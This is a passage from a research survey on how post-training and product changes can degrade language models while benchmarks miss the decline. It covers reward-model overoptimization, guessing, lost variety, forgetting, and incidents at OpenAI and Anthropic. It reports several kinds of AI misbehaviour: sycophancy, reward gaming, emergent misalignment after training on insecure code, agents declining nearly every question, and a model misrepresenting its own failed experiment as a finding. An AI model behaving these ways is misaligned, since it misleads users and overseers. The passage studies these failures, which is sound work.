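Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Like VMAF, it turns a limited set of human judgements into a formula that can grade new cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when training pushes such a score too far. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy models on these choices, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

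The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this, one asks how many times likelier the new model is than the old one to give each answer, takes the logarithm, and averages it over the new model's answers. Let *d* be the square root of the result. In the simplest kind of optimisation, the model generates *n* answers and the proxy picks the best, which gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The change in the gold score then follows

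gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, it would be best to choose among about 1,400 answers, and choosing among more would give worse results. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces *d* inside the brackets, and the gold score again rises and then falls.

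Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once the answers get very long. The likely cause is therefore a target that rewards the wrong behaviour. Independent bell-curve noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model. Lack of capacity is less likely, because language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although this comparison covers only two sizes.

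The main limit of this experiment is that the "true" quality scores came from a model. If the gold model does not measure something people care about, neither curve reflects it. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture and may have missed the same flaws, in which case real people might have seen a decline sooner.

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons,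 whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it supports about twice the divergence but only about 40 per cent more gain.

### Guessing and overconfidence

On mathematics and programming tasks, developers often don't need a reward model, because a program can check the final answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward therefore encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes.

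In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems. Before and after training, they gave the models problems with no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so on 30 per cent of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The rate also fell for the other three models.

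As a simple remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Trained this way, the same model declined to answer 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85 per cent, compared with 90 per cent after ordinary training. Part of that drop may come from flawed training data, since the researchers' own check suggests that about one in eight of the "unanswerable" problems could be solved. The model also declined to answer 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9 per cent. However, that set contained no answerable questions, so a model that always declined would have done just as well.

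Remedies of this kind can overshoot. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), search agents received a fixed reward of only 0.05 for declining to answer, yet when reinforcement learning started from scratch, they ended up declining 99.9 per cent of the time. This is probably because an untrained agent answers so few questions correctly that declining earns a higher reward, and once it always declines, it makes no attempts that could earn more.

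Calibration, a related quality, is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated sets.

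| Reward used in training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness-only reward, calibration improved on the questions the model had trained for and got worse elsewhere. Part of the improvement may come simply from higher accuracy. If a model always states 90 per cent confidence and its accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, its calibration error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, though it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also used a measure that counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy. After training on mathematics,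 a model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and this measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The third row of the table comes from a reward of *a* − (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

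If the penalty were logarithmic, another standard way to score forecasts, a model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50 per cent confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly chosen rewards can produce this behaviour on practical datasets.

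Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses when trained for better calibration. Damani and colleagues found that their reward lowered accuracy by less than a point on questions similar to the training set and not at all on others, while Ma and colleagues found that the same reward noticeably reduced accuracy on competition mathematics. Ma and colleagues avoided most of this loss by rewarding the words of the solution only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. The resulting model had the capacity for both, since it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

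### Better answers with less variety

Evaluators who grade answers one at a time can't see whether a model gives everyone the same answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines the variety of answers from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer published versions from every stage of training. It measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, using prompts from 15 tasks. Two versions that went through the full sequence of training kept 38 and 34 per cent of the variety of the base model, the version before any of these stages. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93 per cent.

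The biggest single loss of variety, 62 per cent, came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by only two other models. The other fully trained version learned from more mixed examples, and at the same stage its variety was 38 per cent below the base model's. This suggests that the choice of examples can matter as much as the training method.

The trade-off is clearest in stories. A judging model preferred both fully trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, but those stories varied 63 per cent less. The versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all the variety but won only about half the comparisons.

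Some of the lost variety was worthless, because a weak model gives many different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared only correct answers. On one test of following instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained, so most of it was lost variety among correct answers. On a test of simple programs, only 38 per cent remained.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared solution methods instead of wording. For each of 240 questions, they used another model to classify the methods in 16 answers from a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers, so training did more than narrow the range of methods.

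Having fewer methods can matter when a user can make many attempts at a problem. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model solved 33 per cent of problems on a single attempt, up from 16 per cent before training. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90 per cent and the trained model 83 per cent, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems. On the 2025 papers, and on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the trained model stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts.

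A correctness reward neither penalises nor encourages variety. A model that spreads its answers over ten correct solutions gets the same reward as one that always repeats one of them. Variety therefore depends on the starting model, the examples and the details of training.

### Forgetting

Cheng and colleagues also tested abilities unrelated to mathematics. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on mathematics, once by reinforcement learning (RL) and once by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions from a larger Qwen model. All figures are percentages.

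| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma before | Gemma, RL | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
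| Correct refusals (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved some abilities it did not target and weakened others. Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen worse at using tools but made Gemma better. Supervised fine-tuning did much more damage, though it also raised Qwen's score on a set of hard science questions from 42 to 56 per cent. These results qualify the earlier finding in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well to other areas while supervised fine-tuning does not. They are closer to the results of *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which reported that both methods can weaken skills other than reasoning, and that reinforcement learning usually weakens them less.

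The largest drops may overstate what the models lost. On two other tests, both models scored exactly zero after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests they no longer answered in the format the scoring program required.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that its developer had specialised for programming. When they asked it who was president of the United States, it might answer and then continue with code. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the model still had at least some of the knowledge, but a user who doesn't supply them still gets a worse answer.

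Harmon and colleagues compared the answers of almost 30 pairs of models, before and after further training, question by question, as the studies of churn did. They counted a change from right to wrong as forgetting and subtracted the changes that lucky guesses would produce. For example, if a model scores 70 per cent on four-option questions both before and after training, about 3 per cent of the questions would go from right to wrong by luck alone. After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the largest losses in culture and factual knowledge, while gains in mathematics and logic were often large. Earlier laboratory studies had reported much more forgetting, often after training models on a series of narrow tasks. Commercial developers' usual methods seem to avoid the most severe forgetting.

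Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them considerably. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because the model learns from its own answers, which it was already fairly likely to give. Supervised fine-tuning may use examples very unlike anything the model would have written.

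Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation directly in a small experiment on handwritten digits. The network had to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit, so many labellings were correct. When they used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labelling closest to the network's existing behaviour, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of examples mattered more than the training method.

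Limiting drift is thus a reasonable protection against forgetting, but it does not correct a bad target. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty on drift made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would have, and gave no better gold score for the same amount of drift.

Developers can also keep training the model on its old abilities. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and others in which mixing in synthetic examples of earlier tasks reduced forgetting. Developers can also average the model's parameters from before and after training. A 2024 study by Lin and others found that this helped after training on human preferences, but Harmon and colleagues did not find it reliable across the methods they tested.

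### Safety after narrow training

Training a model on a few bad examples can have surprising side effects. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that this did not happen with models trained on secure code, or with models trained on insecure code when the prompts asked for it for teaching purposes. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports it in models that also process images.

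Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect more systematically, with eight models, 13 sets of training examples and 3,202 test items. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They removed test items on the same subject as the training, so a model trained on insecure code was not scored on writing malware. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the likely cause is the bad answers rather than fine-tuning itself.

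Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. An evaluator who saw only the overall rate would have treated them as equally bad. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance.

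*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect as the model's earlier safety training eroding. Disuse alone can't explain this, because writing secure code gives a model no more practice in refusing dangerous requests than writing insecure code does. The insecure examples reward bad behaviour, and the model applies it more widely than anyone intended. Preference training can have a similar result when people reward flattery, as probably happened with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

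Training on harmless, checkable tasks looks safer. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming maintained or improved the safety of Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, tested on five sets of harmful or controversial prompts. In their theoretical model, training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a factor that grows with its success on the training target, so the share of safe answers stays the same if safe and unsafe answers succeed equally often.

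This argument treats each prompt separately, but training changes parameters that all prompts share, and emergent misalignment shows that the effects can spread widely. In a counterexample from the table above, Qwen's score for correct refusals fell from 74.0 to 66.3 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two studies used different models and tests, and Cho and colleagues trained their own models on easy problems and stopped early, which may have limited the drift. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can therefore leave safety intact, but developers have to check each time.

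### Do models run out of room?

If competition for capacity caused most of these losses, larger models should lose less. Harmon and colleagues did find somewhat less forgetting in larger models, but larger models lose more variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models produce more varied answers than smaller ones, but less varied answers after supervised fine-tuning. Training on more examples reduced variety further. Larger models probably lose more variety because they can imitate their training examples more closely, including how similar those examples are to each other.

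The experiments on "I don't know" are also evidence against a shortage of parameters as the explanation. Shi and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline when 10 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable. When the share was 30 per cent, the extra practice was enough for it to decline about nine times in ten, with no added parameters and about the same accuracy on solvable problems.

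Practice is limited too, though, so the comparison with a codec's bit budget works better here. In a training set of fixed size, every unanswerable problem takes the place of a solvable one. When half the problems were unanswerable, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent. Another model of the same size, which had already been trained to follow instructions, stayed between 50 and 53 per cent whatever the mixture. The first model may have lost accuracy because it had less practice at solving problems, or because it declined problems it could have solved. To tell these apart, researchers would have to add unanswerable problems without removing solvable ones, and count how often the model declines a solvable one.

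## Reports from systems in use: declines that evaluations did not show

Commercial developers rarely publish before-and-after tests of their products like those in the training experiments. However, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have explained how several changes that made their products worse got past their checks. In these cases several things often changed at once, and the company chose what to disclose. But the accounts cover widely used products and describe what developers looked at before deciding a new version was good enough.

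### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company initially assessed that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

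An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.6 points lower on the thumbs data. If the thumbs data have 10 per cent of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.12 points overall. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 points, so training favours flattery even though the scores on the main signal have not changed.

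Before release, OpenAI tested the updated model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with reactions to the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version. Among the expert testers who tried the model by hand, some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems.

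OpenAI therefore had to weigh good measurements against a few people's unease, and it decided to release the new version. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

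The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it and the new reward both drew on users' thumbs ratings, which OpenAI lists among the results it looks at in such tests. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, a reward based on their approval encourages flattery, and a test based on their approval will score that flattery as an improvement. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. An answer can please someone at the time but serve them badly over several months.

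Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the decision to a professional habit. AI researchers are good at raising measured scores, and with so many measurements available, they can easily assume that these cover everything important. Lambert also suggests that OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and then optimised too hard against it. That would make the episode a commercial example of Gao and colleagues' curve, but OpenAI has not confirmed Lambert's explanation.

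Lambert also suggests that the update may have been a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. The good average would then have been accurate, with the loss confined to one kind of use. This partly fits OpenAI's account, which says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A weakness in answering questions such as whether to leave a job could therefore matter much more than it had when people mainly asked for facts or programs.

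This case matches what the comparison with codecs predicts more closely than any other from products in use. The model became more sycophantic than the previous version while the measured results looked good, and the likely cause was how OpenAI had weighted its training signals. The case also shows that an unmeasured quality can depend on a training signal that nobody thinks of as protecting it. But OpenAI has published no figures for the evaluations that looked good or for the increase in sycophancy. It also hasn't published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed.

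OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release. It also committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B test results are good. This last commitment is more interesting than the sycophancy tests, because those tests will detect only one kind of problem.

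### Faults in serving a model

A product can also get worse while the model stays the same. A large amount of ordinary software sends each request to a server, runs the model's calculations and returns the text. Faults in that software can make the output worse, just as a scratched disc or a bad network connection can spoil a well-encoded film.

Three overlapping faults in Anthropic's systems lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses more often than they should have. Users complained of weaker and inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults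 affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes and put a remedy in place for each by 12 September.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting. One reason, according to its published postmortem, quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray character appears mid-answer but the rest is correct, an evaluation that checks only the final result records a success. The user still sees the character and may have to remove it from code before the code will run. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the faults.

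Averages make such faults harder to see. If a fault affects 16 per cent of requests and lowers accuracy on those by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. During most hours, the faults affected a smaller share of requests than that. An evaluation whose questions do not reach the faulty servers will show no decline.

These faults are good evidence that evaluations can miss a decline that users notice, but nobody introduced them in pursuit of a score.

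### Three changes to Claude Code

A less clear-cut case came in the spring of 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which Claude writes and edits programs, reported that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes in the product, none of which altered the underlying models.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Effect | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
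|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent | Slightly lower quality on most tasks, with much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | No problem found |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No decline in several weeks of testing |

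Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort. A model that reasons for longer usually gives better answers, but at the high setting Claude sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests did show a small loss of quality at the lower setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It tried to make the setting more visible so that people could change it. Most kept the default, and after more complaints Anthropic restored the higher one.

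The change that deleted old reasoning was also meant to save time and money, but it contained a programming error. Claude Code should have deleted the old reasoning once, when a user returned after an idle hour. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later step of the session, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The error passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

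The instruction to write less is the most relevant of the three. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, tended to write at length, which helped it on hard problems but used more computation. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing showed no decline, so the company released the change with the new model. In the later investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

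This is a small but direct example of a developer cutting back on one thing, checking the result with a limited suite and missing a loss elsewhere. The evidence for the size of the loss is thin, though. When engineers run many evaluations, one score may fall by chance. If rerunning an unchanged version altered the outcome of a fifth of the tasks, roughly the rate that Kaplan measured on hard problems, the net change on a 500-task test would have a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a 3-point drop on one such test could easily be chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic does not report how many tasks the evaluation had or how many other evaluations showed no change.

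Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. A few users collected their own evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from investigating problems first to changing the code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in the audit, but a measured change in behaviour over thousands of sessions is much stronger evidence than an impression that the tool feels worse. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find the faults.

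The company's remedies include gradual releases and a broad suite of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers have. Many employees had been using a version for testing new features, so their daily work was a poor check on what customers were getting.

### What Sam Altman said about GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Fidji Simo, another OpenAI executive, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red.

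At a public meeting with developers in January 2026, someone complained to Altman that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." Altman added that he hoped future versions would be much better at writing than GPT-4.5 had been. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said OpenAI had prioritized coding and reasoning, and he attributed the weaker writing to limited resources.

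Altman's remark is the most direct testimony available that a major developer neglected one quality because it was working on others. He had little to gain by admitting this, so the remark is more credible than an unprompted claim of success would be. It also fits the theory of scarce effort better than the GPT-4o case does, since OpenAI apparently gave good writing less attention rather than rewarding bad writing.

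Altman gave no measurements with this remark, and by "resources" he could have meant staff time, training data or computing power. If the main shortage was staff time, the model may have had enough capacity for both skills. GPT-4.5 was an earlier, separate model, not the version just before GPT-5.2, so writing may have declined from one version to the next or may only have improved less than it could have. Altman also did not say what OpenAI's own tests of writing had shown. If they had shown a loss and the company accepted it, this would be a known tradeoff, like the change in reasoning effort, rather than a failure of evaluation.

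### Which declines become public

All these explanations followed complaints from users, so the record contains only losses that users could notice. People quickly notice flattery and forgetfulness, but they are much less likely to notice that a model has become slightly worse at estimating the dose of a medicine, because a wrong dose can look plausible. Nobody can count the invoices that Xerox scanners altered for the same reason. Companies also decide which complaints to investigate and how much to publish. A developer may find it easier to admit to a software fault it can repair than to a trade-off it intends to keep.

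The record also doesn't show whether declines of this kind accompany one update in five or one in a hundred. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many smaller changes, and it has published no comparable review of the others.

Users can also perceive a decline when nothing has changed. Suppose a tool gives a bad answer 10 per cent of the time, and each user asks it 20 questions a week. The average user gets two bad answers, but about 4 per cent of users will get five or more by chance, and to them the tool will seem suddenly much worse. Among a million users, about 43,000 people each week would have a sincere complaint about a tool that hasn't changed. If the tool does get worse, the additional complaints are mixed in with these. Anthropic found early reports about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation for much the same reason.

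People also suspect motives that the evidence does not support. Lambert mentions respected members of the AI community who believed OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose, to keep people using it, and withdrew the update only because of the reaction. Lambert thinks a mistake in training and evaluation is the better explanation. OpenAI's account supports that view, though OpenAI is not a neutral source.

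### Code that passes the tests

Comparisons of benchmark scores with finished work avoid some of these problems, because outside researchers choose the tasks and publish the results whether good or bad. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. The projects' maintainers also care whether a patch is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

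METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches as they would in their ordinary work (METR, 2026). The 296 patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and addressed 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

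METR used that figure, 0.68, to allow for differences of opinion between reviewers. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 per cent of the problems and the maintainers would accept them on 25 per cent. Dividing 25 by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 37 per cent, which reduces the gap from 35 points to 23. The adjusted gap averaged 24 points across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half the patches that passed the tests.

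METR acknowledges that the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent figure. That figure is based on only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent. In the example, that would put the gap between 15 and 29 points, which is still substantial.

The models may have been capable of better work than the gap suggests. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer usually would, and METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The review also differed from normal practice in ways that could have raised or lowered the models' results. Maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, but METR told them to ignore the absence of new tests, which they would normally require.

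The changes from one model to the next are more informative about hidden losses than the average gap. The maintainers reviewed 51 passing patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60 from Claude 4 Opus, so the later model did better on the benchmark, but the number of acceptable patches hardly rose. For many problems that the earlier model had failed, the later model wrote a patch that worked but was badly written. The next Claude model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had only 63 passing patches, but its code was clearly better written. The benchmark therefore gave too much credit for the first improvement and almost none for the second. Code quality improved in the last step, although the tests do not score it, and none of these results show that it declined.

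METR also found that the models' adjusted acceptance rate was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than their benchmark score. If the difference is real, it would suggest that developers were increasingly improving what the tests score. But it was not significant at the 5 per cent level, and it shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

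An earlier METR study compared test results with its own staff's code review on 18 tasks, using one model. Those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the two results are hard to combine. Tests can also be too strict. In a discussion of coding evaluations, OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and that such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this problem in a sample of 27 problems and found it in one.

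### Similar index scores, different work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In the autumn of 2026 it also began grading models on its own everyday work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the method in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and made one attempt without human help.

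In the October round, the best models met about 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a supervisor would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from and still produced a cluttered chart. Both did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined. Results are changing fast, and Epoch had already removed one charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try.

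GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 roughly tied in that round, although Astra led by 169 to 166 on the index. In November, their successors had roughly equal scores at the top of the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent in the hand grading, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Hong found that none of the six models, including these two, met Epoch's standard for employees.

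A composite score can easily hide such a difference because models with different strengths can get the same total. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee had already broken down the index for the earlier pair and found that Astra led in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The size of the November gap is quite uncertain because it is an average over only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap of 17 points would then be more than twice the standard error, so it would probably be real.

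Epoch's tasks are also only one sample of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. The researchers left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to cover the work where the best models will be most valuable. Even when an evaluation is based on real work, someone has to choose its weights. A law firm and a research group could reasonably pick different models after reading the two sets of results.

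A gap between two companies' models does not show that either one declined. GPT-6.2 Astra may always have been weaker at this kind of work, for reasons unrelated to the index. If the tasks and grading stayed much the same, Epoch's two rounds allow a rough comparison of each model with its predecessor. Between October and November, OpenAI's model stayed at 65 per cent while Anthropic's rose from 65 to about 82. Those figures show no decline in OpenAI's model on Epoch's work, and at most a failure to match Anthropic's improvement.

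## Surveys of benchmark suites: what they score and how far it predicts the rest

Epoch's hand grading found a large gap between two models with nearly the same index score, but that was one comparison over 11 tasks. A composite score could still predict most of what it leaves out if the unscored qualities usually rise and fall with the scored ones. Evaluators have now run many of the same tests on hundreds of models, so researchers can check how often this happens.

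### The weights in one composite score

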